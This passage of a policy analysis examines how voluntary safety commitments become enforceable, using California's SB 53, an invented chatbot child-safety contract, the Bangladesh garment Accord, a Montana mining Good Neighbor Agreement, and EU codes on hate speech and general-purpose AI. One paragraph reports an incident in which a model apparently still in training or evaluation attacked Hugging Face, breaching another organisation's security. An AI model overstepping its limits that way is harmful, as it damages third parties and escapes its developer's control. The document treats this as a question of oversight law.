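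The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. That is a reason to question OpenAI's test results, but a high rank on a benchmark does not prove that a model meets the framework's definition of autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. The objection about timing is stronger, because outsiders cannot rely on an unclear safeguard before a model's release if the company can wait until that day to explain it. The good-faith exemption might protect OpenAI's statements about compliance but, as the analysis describes it, does not cover a failure to follow the framework.

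Nolan reports that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed. In October, the California Department of Justice said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state laws more broadly.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a larger gap in California's SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico, the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. With the legislative session in its last days, it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act.

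The caption of Bonta's later suit over the attack lists the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" business practices, so prosecutors can use it to bring claims based on violations of other laws.

A civil-society group could use SB 53 indirectly by persuading a developer to write an agreed safeguard into its framework. If the safeguard concerned catastrophic risk, such as having outsiders test before each release whether a model helps users make biological weapons, the state could penalise the developer for skipping it. The group would still depend on the attorney general to act, and the developer could later remove the safeguard if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. A promise about ordinary harm to children could not be enforced this way, though SB 1119 covers some of the same harms.

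### Redrafting a vague promise

Consider a developer that promises "a high level of safety for children". A civil-society group might ask for the following instead.

The following agreement is invented for illustration. The developer promises that, from 1 July 2027, at least 99 per cent of its chatbot's replies in each test will offer a crisis line and describe no method of self-harm. Every three months, the developer must have a university laboratory approved by the civil-society group send the chatbot 2,000 new messages about self-harm from an account for a 13-year-old. The laboratory will publish the result within 30 days. The developer makes its promises to the group and for the benefit of Californian users aged 13 to 17, and the group, or a parent acting for such a user, may ask a court to order the developer to keep them. The developer will pay the group 500,000 dollars for each failed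 test, which the group must spend on crisis services for children. The developer will also tell parents on its website that it has accepted these promises. In return for these promises, the group will not sponsor a ballot measure on chatbots before 1 January 2030. Both parties intend the agreement to be legally binding until then, and neither may change it alone.

Each addition makes a different kind of enforcement possible:

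| Addition | Route it opens |
| --- | --- |
| Measure: 99 per cent of 2,000 replies | Contract, because the term is definite; the European rule on codes, because the commitment is firm and verifiable |
| Date: 1 July 2027 | Contract, because the developer can no longer answer that it is still working towards the goal |
| Monitor: a laboratory that must test every quarter | Evidence for every route; unlike Wal-Mart, the developer has a duty to inspect |
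| Beneficiary: users aged 13 to 17 | Contract claims by parents, who are not parties |
| Remedy: a court order and 500,000 dollars | Contract, without proof of the group's own financial loss |
| Exchange: no ballot measure before 2030 | Contract, because each side gives something |
| Notice to parents | Deception claims in the United States and the European Union |

If the laboratory finds 60 bad replies in the first test, the chatbot has scored 97 per cent, so the group can claim 500,000 dollars and ask a judge to order a fix. If the developer's website still tells parents that the chatbot meets the standard, a prosecutor can also act. A German association could demand a signed undertaking about the same claim if the developer also made it to German customers. SB 53 would not apply, because the clause does not concern catastrophic risk.

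The agreed sum gives a developer less reason to fix the problem as the agreement nears its end. A developer that failed all ten tests before the agreement ended would pay 5 million dollars, so it would save money by making a 3 million dollar fix at once. But if only five tests were left, the remaining payments would total 2.5 million, and continuing to fail would be cheaper than the fix. The group could ask for a larger sum, but an American judge might then refuse to enforce it on the grounds that it is a penalty. The right to seek a court order therefore becomes more valuable towards the end of the term.

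A developer with millions of young users would probably object most to the parents' right to sue. In California, Common Sense Media accepted a text that left enforcement of the new duties to the attorney general. A group in the same position could give up the parents' right in paragraph 3 but keep its own. The developer would avoid thousands of possible claimants, and the group could still sue without waiting for a public official to act.

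## Two binding contracts in other industries

In 2013 clothing brands and trade unions signed a contract with most of the features of that invented agreement, including outside inspectors, deadlines and a right to go to arbitration. A mining company in Montana had signed one with three citizens' groups in 2000. Both contracts are legally binding and have run long enough to test whether they also bind in practice.

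### Why the clothing brands signed

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in the Dhaka area that housed five garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Three weeks later two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013). *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, a history by the International Accord, which now runs the programme, lists 40 brands and eight Bangladeshi unions among the first signatories. By July 2015 the number of brands had risen to 220.

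The parties could move quickly because they had an earlier draft. Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour-rights groups, says that unions and campaigners had spent months discussing a safety memorandum with several companies. Gap contributed to the text in 2011 but then refused to sign. In October 2012 it announced that it would keep monitoring its suppliers itself.

The Accord is close to a direct agreement between companies and civil society, because unions represent workers and no government signed it. But it has many parties, and the labour-rights groups could sign only as witnesses. The arbitration clause covers disputes "between the parties", so witnesses apparently cannot bring a case.

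Factory owners did not sign either. *Fears for Bangladesh garment workers as safety agreement nears an end* (Paton, 2021) lists them among the signatories, but the 2013 text has signature lines only for unions and companies. The owners' absence caused trouble later because the brands and unions had agreed on rules for buildings they did not own.

### From inspection to repair

The 2013 Accord works in six steps:

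1. A steering committee runs the programme. Unions and companies each choose up to three members, and the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, supplies a neutral chair. If the two sides split evenly, the chair's vote decides.
2. The committee appoints a safety inspector who does not work for any brand, union or factory. It cannot interfere with inspections or reports unless there is clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.
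3. The inspector's staff examine the factories, and should make all reasonable efforts to visit each one within two years.
4. The inspector sends a report to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands within two weeks, and publishes it within six. If workers are in severe and imminent danger, the inspector must warn everyone immediately.
5. Each brand must require its suppliers to make the repairs by fixed deadlines.
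6. If a supplier refuses, the brand must warn it and, if that fails, stop buying from it.

Full inspection and repair apply to the factories that together make at least 65 per cent of each brand's Bangladeshi output. Occasional suppliers get a more limited first inspection, but must also make repairs if it reveals a high risk.

The duty to stop buying gives the contract force over factories that never signed it. A factory that supplies ten signatories and refuses to install fire doors could lose all ten as customers. Wal-Mart's supplier code, by contrast, gave the company a right to inspect factories but no duty to do so.

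The Accord also deals with the cost of repairs, which a factory on thin margins might not be able to pay. Brands must negotiate prices that make the repairs financially feasible, or help in some other way, such as a loan. For the first two years, they also had to maintain orders from their main suppliers where this was commercially viable. Without that clause, a brand could have responded to a bad report by moving its orders to another country. If a factory closes for repairs, the brands must require it to keep paying its workers for up to six months.

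The brands pay for the inspections in proportion to how much they produce in Bangladesh, up to 500,000 dollars a year each. If the programme cost a hypothetical 10 million dollars a year, a brand with 3 per cent of the production would pay 300,000, and one with 8 per cent would pay the maximum of 500,000 instead of 800,000.

The committee publishes a list of all the factories and the inspection reports, but it keeps confidential which brands buy from which factory. A reader can therefore learn that a factory has locked exits but not which brands it supplies, unless those brands publish their own supplier lists.

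A union that thinks a brand has broken the Accord first takes the dispute to the steering committee, which has 21 days to decide. Either side can then appeal to binding arbitration. The winner can enforce the award in the courts of the loser's home country under the New York Convention, a treaty on foreign arbitration awards, so the union doesn't have to rely on a Bangladeshi court or a prosecutor.

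### What inspectors found and factories repaired

By October 2018 inspectors had identified more than 122,000 safety violations and confirmed repairs for about 90 per cent of them, according to a Bangladeshi manufacturer writing in FashionUnited's *Remembering Rana Plaza*. Brands also ended contracts with nearly 200 factories because of poor safety standards, Paton reports. She adds that these factories had 2 million workers, but that would average about 10,000 each, which is implausible. The figure probably covers the whole programme, since *BGMEA says it wasn’t part of talks on new Bangladesh safety pact* (2021), a bdnews24.com report, gives 2 million as the workforce of some 1,600 factories that labour activists say became safer.

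The programme has grown since then. Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026) gives these figures for Bangladesh at the end of August 2026:

| Measure | Total |
| --- | --- |
| Participating brands | 246 |
| Factories covered | 1,759 |
| Workers in those factories | 2.8 million |
| Inspections | More than 76,000 |
| Safety problems found | Almost 294,000 |
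| Average progress on repairs | 81 per cent |

The fall from about 90 to 81 per cent doesn't necessarily mean that factories have become more dangerous, because new factories join with defects, inspectors keep finding more in the old ones, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. But hundreds of factories still have unrepaired defects, thirteen years after the brands promised repairs by mandatory deadlines.

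Nobody can say exactly how many of the repairs the Accord caused. Other national and international programmes were inspecting export factories at the same time, and the manufacturer in FashionUnited credits regulation and pressure from buyers as well as the Accord's enforceable rules. The evidence is still much better than Thorn's reports on AI developers, because independent engineers recorded the defects and checked the repairs.

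### Two cases against brands

In 2016, the unions used the arbitration clause to bring cases against two global fashion brands. According to the law firm Freshfields, their two main allegations were that the brands had failed to make suppliers finish repairs by the deadlines and had failed to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered the cases and summarizes them in *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). The unions filed the first case in July 2016 and the second in October. In September 2017 the three arbitrators accepted that they had jurisdiction, and they planned a hearing for March 2018. Both brands settled before the hearing, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018.

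The terms of the December settlement are confidential, according to Freshfields' *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings*. IndustriALL announced that, under the January settlement, the brand would pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund for the unions' work on pay and conditions. IndustriALL (2018) reported that by July the brands had met all the terms and paid more than $2.3 million towards repairs. Because the January settlement alone came to $2.3 million, it is unclear how much cash the other brand contributed.

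The payments show that the Accord could make a reluctant brand spend money, though perhaps not much more than it already owed. Two million dollars for 150 factories is about 13,000 dollars each. If the money went on repairs the brand should have helped finance anyway, the delay cost it little beyond legal fees and the 300,000 dollars. A payment that small deters a breach only when the company is almost certain to be caught. Brands in Bangladesh could realistically expect to be caught, because inspectors recorded which repairs were late.

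The arbitrators also ordered that the brands' names stay secret, so shoppers could not punish them. The cases are therefore unusually good evidence of what legal force can achieve without bad publicity. But secrecy also removed the threat of bad publicity, which might have deterred other brands. And because both cases ended in settlements, no arbitrator ruled on what "financially feasible" requires a brand to pay.

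Even large union federations relied on free legal help, provided by a team from the law firm Covington & Burling, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*. The earlier of the two settlements came 17 months after the unions filed their first claim. A small charity with the same contractual right might never have been able to use it.

### The company-led Alliance

Gap, Walmart, Target and other American companies stayed out of the Accord and in the same year set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which Paton calls "less-constraining". Unions did not sign it, so they had no comparable right to take a member to arbitration. The Alliance disbanded in 2018, while the Accord's signatories extended their agreement.

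Clean Clothes Campaign had criticised Gap's earlier independent programme for lacking transparency, excluding workers and failing to promise suppliers prices that would pay for repairs. The Alliance was more ambitious than Gap's programme because its members acted together. Michael Posner, a professor of ethics and finance at New York University, told Paton that both the Accord and the Alliance had forced rival companies to cooperate and take more responsibility for their suppliers.

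It is therefore hard to show that the Accord's legal force made its factories safer than the Alliance's. Brands chose which scheme to join, and the more committed ones may have preferred the stricter contract. Some factories also supplied members of both, so a repair could count as a success for either. The clearest effect of the Accord's legal force is the 2.3 million dollars. If the two brands had belonged only to the Alliance, the unions could have campaigned against them but could not have brought the cases.

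### The factory owners and the later agreements

The 2013 Accord ran for five years, and its signatories then extended it for three while they prepared to hand over to a local body. The RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, or RSC, took over the inspections, training and complaints in June 2020. Labour groups, brands and factory owners each hold six of the 18 seats on its board, so the owners gained a third of the votes in the organisation that inspects their factories.

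The unions feared that the brands' promises would no longer be legally binding. In May 2021 they walked out of the talks on a new agreement, and the two sides kept the old one in force with a three-month extension. Kalpona Akter, who leads a union federation with some 150,000 members, told PRI in *Just a respite* (2021) that if the Accord expired, "the pre-Rana situation of self-monitoring returns". By her count, only eight brands were then willing to support another binding agreement.

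Seventy-seven brands had signed the International Accord by 1 September 2021, and 147 had signed by December. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that it kept the main principles of the earlier versions, including legal enforceability, independent oversight and the duty to stop doing business with suppliers that refuse to operate safely.

Factory owners were furious. Faruque Hassan, who headed the manufacturers' association BGMEA, said the organisers had told him the agreement was bilateral and had nothing to do with the owners. An official of a second association argued that a court order had ended the Accord in Bangladesh and that it could not return under another name. The owners had a reasonable complaint about being left out of talks on how to run their own factories. But brands can choose their suppliers, so they could promise the unions to avoid unsafe ones without the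 suppliers' permission.

The brands and unions renewed the International Accord in 2023 for three years, with an automatic extension for three more. IndustriALL's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord* counted 199 brands that October. In September 2026 the Accord announced that it had reached 300 brands, which together buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan.

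The part that covers Bangladesh is less secure than these numbers suggest. It is a separate agreement under the International Accord that expires on 31 December 2026, and in late summer the parties were still preparing to negotiate a renewal. They have also struggled to extend its scope. Under an earlier notice that appears alongside the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026), workers would be able to use the complaints system for problems such as unpaid wages, as well as safety, from November 2025. By February 2026 that expansion was on hold until the RSC's board produced a plan to roll it out gradually.

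The Accord also does nothing for workers in factories that supply no signatory. In 2025, a factory fire in Dhaka's Mirpur district killed at least 16 people trapped behind locked exits. As far as the International Accord knew, no signatory had listed the factory as a supplier, so the programme's inspectors would not have checked the doors.

### Leaving at the end of a term

A brand cannot easily leave the Accord during a fixed term, but it can decline to sign up for the next one. Pakistan has had its own accord since 2023, and four companies, including the German brand Hugo Boss and the Polish group LPP, said they would not join its renewal for 2026. IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* called their refusal "completely unacceptable" but did not suggest that they had broken a contract.

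Campaigners turned to publicity instead. FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord* (2026) reports that they protested outside a Hugo Boss shop in London on the anniversary of Rana Plaza. Because Hugo Boss lists its suppliers and the inspection reports are public, they could point to one of its factories, Kamal Mills, where inspectors had found lockable gates and stored goods obstructing the exits. Hugo Boss still belongs to the wider International Accord, which shows that a company can accept the general framework and leave the part that costs it money in a particular country.

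### Why the Accord has lasted

People close to the Accord give several reasons for its survival. Akter stresses its legal force and the "phenomenal" involvement it gave unions and workers. Posner emphasises public outrage after Rana Plaza, which brought competing brands together. The manufacturer in FashionUnited adds regulation, public scrutiny and pressure from customers. These explanations complement each other, since outrage helps explain why brands signed in 2013 but not why they were still paying for inspections a decade later.

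The structure of the clothing trade also helped. The brands were the factories' customers, so a threat to stop buying was serious. With 220 brands in the Accord by 2015, many of a signatory's competitors were also paying for inspections, which reduced the hold-out problem. The defects were physical, so an engineer could see whether a factory had installed a fire door and could return later to check again.

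### The mine and its neighbours

The Montana contract is much closer to a two-sided deal. The *Good Neighbor Agreement* (2000) is between the Stillwater Mining Company, which mines platinum and palladium, and three non-profits: the Northern Plains Resource Council, which ranchers, farmers and conservationists founded in 1972, and two of its local affiliates. Odziemkowska and Dorobantu found that Canadian mining firms had hundreds of contracts with indigenous communities by 2013, so when World Resources Institute's *Community Benefits Snapshot* calls the agreement unique within the mining industry, that may be true only of its details.

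The company needed permits to develop two mines. In November 1998 the authorities approved an expansion of the Stillwater mine that would remove its limit of 2,000 tons of ore a day. Three months later two of the groups sued Montana's environmental regulator to overturn that decision. They were also contesting the permits for the second mine, East Boulder. The company stood to lose most from a long court case, even though it was not the defendant, and it began to negotiate in May 1999.

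### What the groups gave up

The groups dropped the lawsuit permanently. They also promised to try negotiation and mediation before going to court again, and not to appeal permit decisions that result from new technology adopted under the agreement.

The groups kept the right to sue over future permits, but if they challenge an operating permit for one of the mines, the company can suspend the parts of the agreement that concern that mine. After at least 18 months, those parts end unless the parties have resolved the lawsuit. A challenge to the 1999 permit for East Boulder would have let the company cancel the whole agreement immediately. The groups can still criticise a permit at public hearings and in written comments.

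This arrangement deals with the hold-up problem that Baron and Diermeier described. The company can trust the group's promise not to go back to court because the group would lose the company's concessions if it did.

The groups also accepted some limits on what they can publish. They must keep quiet about a breach of the agreement for 60 days if it is the company's first of that kind, the oversight committee approves the company's correction plan, and the company fixes the problem. This grace period does not apply to violations of environmental law. If a member leaks a trade secret, the groups may have to pay $1,000 the first time and $10,000 if the leak was deliberate.

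### What the company owes beyond its permits

In return, the company accepted duties that cover much more than pollution:

- It runs buses to the mines to reduce traffic on country roads.
- It confines housing for its workers to nearby towns or its own land, with a few exceptions.
- It has placed legal restrictions on several ranches it owns, to prevent development.
- It must show the groups any proposed permit change at least three months before applying.
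- It must let them inspect the mines, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take their own water samples.

The agreement's most important duties concern water. It sets trigger levels for pollutants in streams and groundwater. If nutrients such as nitrogen pass the second level, the company must treat the water until they fall back, spending up to 500,000 dollars a year. If any pollutant passes the third level, the company must do the same with no stated spending limit.

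Michael Reisner, a lawyer for Northern Plains, considered access to information the main achievement. He told The Denver Post (2000) that the agreement opened up the company's internal decision-making so that the two sides could try to resolve problems.

### Who pays the groups' experts

A rancher can collect a water sample but may not be able to tell whether the company's plan for storing mining waste is sound. The company therefore pays for the groups' scientists, their travel and some staff time, up to a limit that began at $135,000 a year and rises with inflation.

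The groups choose these experts and the accountant who manages the fund, though the company can dispute a bill. This gives the company less influence than a grant would, because it can't stop paying when it dislikes what an expert finds. Both sides must agree on the yearly budget, but if they fail to agree, the groups can go to arbitration.

For larger studies, the two sides choose an independent specialist together. If they can't agree, each nominates three candidates and may strike two of the other's. If both sides use all their strikes, one candidate from each list remains, and they draw lots between the two. Each side has a reason to nominate people the other could tolerate, because it may end up with the other side's least objectionable nominee.

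### How the parties settle disputes

Each mine has an oversight committee with two members from the company and two from the groups. A decision takes three votes, so each side needs at least one vote from the other. If the committee has not reached a majority after 120 days, either side can demand arbitration. The two sides then negotiate for another 30 days, and if that fails, three arbitrators must decide within 180 days of the demand. A dispute can therefore take most of a year to settle.

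The arbitrators' decision binds the company only up to a limit that depends on the subject:

| Subject | Most the arbitrators can impose |
| --- | --- |
| New technology or practices | $1,000,000 a year |
| Water monitoring | $100,000 a year for each mine |
| Groundwater studies | $200,000 in total |
| Environmental audits | $30,000 per audit year |
| Fish studies | $20,000 per sampling year |
| Most other matters | $100,000 a year, with two cases a year at most |

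If the arbitrators ordered a water-treatment plant that would cost 3 million dollars in one year, the company would have to spend only the first million. The groups could make their case for the rest to its board of directors. These limits probably made the agreement easier for the company to sign, since it could calculate in advance the most it could lose in arbitration.

Disputes over clear duties go to a Montana court instead. If the company refused to let the groups inspect a mine, for example, they could ask a judge to order it to allow the inspection. The contract states that money may not be an adequate remedy, which helps the groups argue for such an order if the judge would rather award damages. In the history of the agreement that both sides signed in 2023, they admit that they have not always agreed but mention no arbitration.

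### A new owner and an old contract

In 2017 the South African company Sibanye bought the mines. In *New owner of Stillwater Mine must remain a good neighbor*, Lundquist noted that African mining companies did not have the best environmental reputation and saw the agreement as protection for the local communities.

The contract survived the company's sale because the groups had prepared for one. It binds the company's successors until mining has ended and the land and water have recovered. The company also had to file a summary with the land records in each county, so that no buyer could claim ignorance. The Stillwater Mining Company still existed under its new owner and signed an amended version in October 2023. Northern Plains Resource Council's *The Story of the Good Neighbor Agreement* (2025) marks the contract's 25th anniversary and lists Sibanye-Stillwater, the renamed parent, as the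 other party.

Some of the company's promises would remain in force even if either side ended the contract. The bus service and the limits on workers' housing would continue until the mines had closed and the land had recovered.

### Nitrogen in the water

The groups consider the agreement a success, and Northern Plains Resource Council's *Good Neighbor Agreement* describes it as "proven successful in protecting our rivers and rural communities". But according to the amended contract, the parties changed it in 2014 because nitrogen levels in the groundwater at East Boulder had risen. They changed it again in 2023 because nitrogen had risen downstream of the discharges at both mines.

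These amendments show that the monitoring works and that the company responds to it. The later one added a plan that covers all the mines' discharges and their cumulative effects together, according to a presentation on the website of Montana DEQ, the state's environmental regulator. But the agreement did not prevent the pollution, and the problem returned nine years later, which suggests that the first response was not enough. It is impossible to tell from the contract alone whether the water would have been worse without the agreement.

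The company's record before 2000 makes the agreement's effect even harder to measure. The parties wrote in the agreement that the company had already won environmental awards and had an exemplary record of obeying the law. Such a company may have been more willing than most to sign, and might have taken some of the same precautions without the agreement.

### Critics of the agreement

Environmentalists were wary at first. Aimee Boulanger of the Mineral Policy Center, a critic of the industry, told Whitney (2000) that she would praise the company once it ran a sustainable mine. But she found the agreement exciting because she thought existing regulations were so weak.

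Later criticism has been about money and growth. Climate and Community Institute's *Enduring mining oversight and mitigation through a focused Good Neighbor Agreement* reports that the budget has "ballooned" to pay for outside engineers. Sibanye and Northern Plains also disagree about how much money the company must set aside to close the mines properly, a cost that could fall on the public if the company went bankrupt. Some local people who support the mines think the agreement holds back the economy, and the arrival of wealthy retirees has deepened the division.

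SEJ's *Can a Mining Corporation Ever Truly Be A Good Neighbor?*, which summarizes a press article, makes the sharper claim that the contract does not account for the mines' planned expansion. The contract's text largely contradicts this. The contract covers all of the company's mining in Montana, and in 2016 the parties added a procedure for reviewing the expansion of the waste sites at both mines. But the groups cannot veto an expansion, and they risk losing their rights under the agreement if they sue to stop one. So although the contract covers expansion, the critics may be right that it is a weak tool against it.

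### Why the Montana agreement has lasted

Paul Hawks, a rancher who helped negotiate the agreement, credits its survival to equal votes and personal trust. He told Public News Service (2020) that having two votes on each side kept everyone talking, and that they came to understand one another as a result. Regular meetings may also have protected the agreement from the staff turnover that GO Lab warned about, because new managers joined a committee with established routines.

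Trust is easier when each side would lose something by leaving. The company cannot move its ore to another state, and as the mines grow it needs new permits, which the groups could challenge. The groups would lose their inspections and the funding for their experts. Those incentives have stayed much the same since 2000, whereas the threat that produced the California chatbot deal faded within months. WORC's *The Good Neighbor Agreement marks twenty years!* (2020) also credits the persistence of the groups' members, who have spent two decades attending the meetings and checking the results.

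## Two European codes with a law behind them

The unions in Bangladesh and the citizens' groups in Montana signed the contracts they enforce. Civil-society groups have had a smaller part in two codes promoted by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The 2016 code covers hate speech on social media, and the 2025 code covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Neither lets a group take a company to court or arbitration, but an EU law with heavy fines now backs each code, so the companies have reasons to comply apart from having signed.

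### The hate-speech code and the groups that left

On 31 May 2016 the Commission agreed a code of conduct with Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and YouTube. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes the code as three pages long, with twelve commitments. The main one was to review most reports of hate speech within 24 hours and remove illegal posts. Eight more companies joined later.

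The Commission and the companies settled the text between them. Two digital-rights organisations, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now, left the EU Internet Forum, the Commission's talks with internet companies about terrorism and hate speech, in protest. EDRi (2016) complained that the Commission had invited no civil-society organisation to the discussions on terrorism. Fortune (2016) reported that the two groups also said they had been "systematically excluded" from the negotiations that led to the code. Four years later, Access Now left the Partnership on AI with a similar complaint.

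They also objected to the code's content. In their joint statement they wrote that it "downgrades the law to a second-class status", because companies would judge posts by their own terms of service. EDRi's *Guide to the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech* (2016) argued that this would damage the enforcement of hate-speech laws and undermine citizens' rights. For instance, the police may never hear of a criminal threat that Facebook deletes under its own rules. Facebook can also delete a lawful post under those rules without a judge considering whether the author had a right to publish it. These critics feared that companies would remove too much as well as too little, so a high removal rate would not have reassured them.

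### How non-profit groups tested the platforms

Other groups chose to take part as testers. Starting in late 2016, the Commission ran a monitoring exercise roughly once a year, and each round lasted about six weeks. Twelve organisations joined the first round, and 36 organisations from 21 countries joined the seventh in early 2022.

A tester looks for posts that she considers illegal and reports them as an ordinary user would. She records whether and how quickly the platform answers, and whether the post disappears. If the platform ignores her, she reports the post again through a channel for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose expertise the platform recognises. She then sends her records to the Commission, which publishes the combined results. The method closely resembles one that the German group jugendschutz.net used earlier in 2016, with government money, to test YouTube, Facebook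 and Twitter.

Unlike Thorn, these testers produced the data themselves. They could because hate speech is publicly visible, whereas a developer's internal safety tests are not.

The work was expensive for small organisations, and nobody paid them for it at first, though some received EU funds from 2018. They also gained access to the companies. Michalon interviewed one group that had struggled to recover its trusted status at Instagram until the code made this possible, and others that TikTok offered the same status after it joined the code in 2020. In November 2022 the trusted flaggers and the companies promised regular meetings and closer cooperation in a joint statement annexed to the code. Michalon treats the groups as full parties to this annex, which makes it the closest to a direct agreement in either European case. However, the groups had only a limited say in its wording, and it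 added no new duty to remove posts.

### Removal rates from 2016 to 2025

The share of reported posts that the platforms removed more than doubled within half a year, reached a plateau and then dropped:

| Testing round | Reported posts removed |
| --- | --- |
| December 2016 | 28.2% |
| May 2017 | 59.1% |
| December 2017 | about 70% |
| December 2018 | about 72% |
| Late 2019 | 71% |
| 2021 | 62.5% |
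| Early 2022 | 63.6% |
| November–December 2025, revised code | 60.6% |

The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* shows that all three large platforms improved between the first two rounds: Facebook from 28.3 to 66.5 per cent, YouTube from 48.5 to 66 and Twitter from 19.1 to about 37.

The companies had strong reasons to improve at the time. After the first results, Věra Jourová, the commissioner responsible, warned them that they would have to act quickly if they wanted to avoid legislation. In March 2017 Germany's justice minister proposed fines of up to 50 million euros for large platforms that failed to deal with illegal posts, and parliament passed the law that June, so the second round took place while the bill was pending. But the platforms had started from a low rate, and setting up a team to answer reports promptly would probably have raised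 it even without a threat.

Nobody has established why the rate fell after 2019. The pandemic began between the fifth and sixth rounds, and one coalition of testers thought that problems such as disinformation about the virus had distracted the platforms. This explanation is less convincing for 2022, when reviews became much slower. Companies reviewed 90.4 per cent of reports within 24 hours in the fifth round, 81 per cent in the sixth and 64.4 per cent in 2022, according to the European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022). Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter cannot explain the 2022 decline, because he took over that October, months after the testing.

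Another possible explanation is that companies lost a reason to score well in December 2020, when the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on how online platforms deal with illegal content. Until then, a company could hope that good results would prevent legislation. The dates fit this explanation, but they also fit the pandemic, and no published evidence shows that any company reasoned this way.

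The average also conceals differences between platforms. According to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021), Instagram's removal rate rose from 42 to 66.2 per cent in the 2021 round and Twitter's from 35.9 to 49.8. TikTok, tested for the first time, removed 80.1 per cent. The overall fall must therefore have come from other platforms, or from testers sending a larger share of their reports to Twitter, which still removed less than average.

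A removal rate is an imperfect measure of compliance because the companies promised to remove illegal posts, and some of the posts that testers reported may have been lawful. A platform that deleted every reported post would score 100 per cent, but EDRi would have objected to the removal of lawful ones.

### What happened when the platforms were not expecting a test

The testers doubted the official figures. When Michalon surveyed them in 2019 and 2022, they rated how accurately the reports showed the platforms' everyday conduct at an average of 2.70 and 2.74 out of 5. The Commission told companies roughly when each test would take place, and a sudden burst of reports from the same organisations could reveal the exact dates. One interviewee said that nobody in the relevant departments took sick leave or went on holiday during the testing period. A Commission official conceded that the companies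 probably knew when they were being tested, but denied that this changed their behaviour.

From 2018, several coalitions of non-profits ran their own tests outside the official rounds. In one project, sCAN, most platforms removed fewer posts within 24 hours than they had in the official rounds, sometimes far fewer. Another, OpCode, found that platforms assessed 98 per cent of reports from Estonia and Slovakia but 2 per cent of the 100 reports from Romania. In January 2023 the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH) and 21 groups began to test five platforms continuously, so that the companies could not relax between tests. Most of the companies fell well short of the code during 2023 and 2024.

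The EU paid for these unofficial tests, which checked the Commission's own figures, and INACH said the Commission was very pleased with the continuous one. The results suggest that the peak of about 70 per cent was partly a response to the official test itself. They also show how a code can change conduct much more during six weeks of the year than during the rest.

### The revised code under the Digital Services Act

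The non-profits' tests contributed to the law that later replaced the purely voluntary system. In 2021 the Commission said that the proposed DSA would address shortcomings the tests had revealed by requiring platforms to run clear reporting systems, give priority to trusted flaggers and tell users the outcome of their reports (European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against illegal hate speech online*).

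On 20 January 2025 the European Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, endorsed a revised code under Article 45 of the DSA. It has twelve signatories. Seven of them, including Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube, have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and face the DSA's strictest duties. According to the Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), an independent auditor checks each year whether these seven have kept their commitments, and the Commission uses the code as a benchmark when it judges how well they limit the risks on their platforms. The other five, including Twitch and Dailymotion, are not subject to those audits.

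Signing remains voluntary, but a large platform that leaves the code must still limit illegal content. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA, as infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* notes. The Commission fined X 120 million euros in December 2025 over verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, so the fine doesn't show how it would treat a platform that ignored hate speech.

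The first tests under the revised code ran from early November to mid-December 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* reports that 41 organisations from 24 countries sent 3,356 notices. Companies removed 60.6 per cent of the reported content and reviewed 57.7 per cent of the notices within 24 hours. Together they met the code's requirement to review at least half in that time.

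The Commission warns against comparing these results with earlier ones, because the method has changed. All the tested platforms except X also disputed many of the cases or classed them as errors, partly because many testers had used the wrong reporting channel. Of the 362 notices TikTok received, only 241 counted as valid.

TikTok removed 67.7 per cent of the valid posts reported through its ordinary channel. In a separate 2025 test by the Slovak group digiQ, TikTok assessed ordinary users' reports in a median of half an hour but left nearly 80 per cent of the content up. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess such users' reports. Platforms removed more than 85 per cent of the illegal posts that experts reported through special channels (INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*). The official and unofficial tests used different samples, so the platforms' behaviour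 may not explain the whole gap. But digiQ's TikTok result shows that a company can meet a deadline for reviewing posts while removing few of them.

### Who wrote the AI code

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, was written after the law behind it. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, with duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, and the code sets out in detail how to fulfil them. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, according to Outlook Business (2025), and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

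About a thousand participants followed the drafting, including developers, academics and civil-society groups. They could attend plenary meetings and send written comments on successive drafts. Developers also had their own workshops with the experts in charge. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained in April 2025 that this amounted to privileged access. The developers' defenders could argue that only the companies could tell the experts whether a proposed test was technically possible. That justifies consulting developers closely, but it doesn't explain why their critics had no equivalent meetings.

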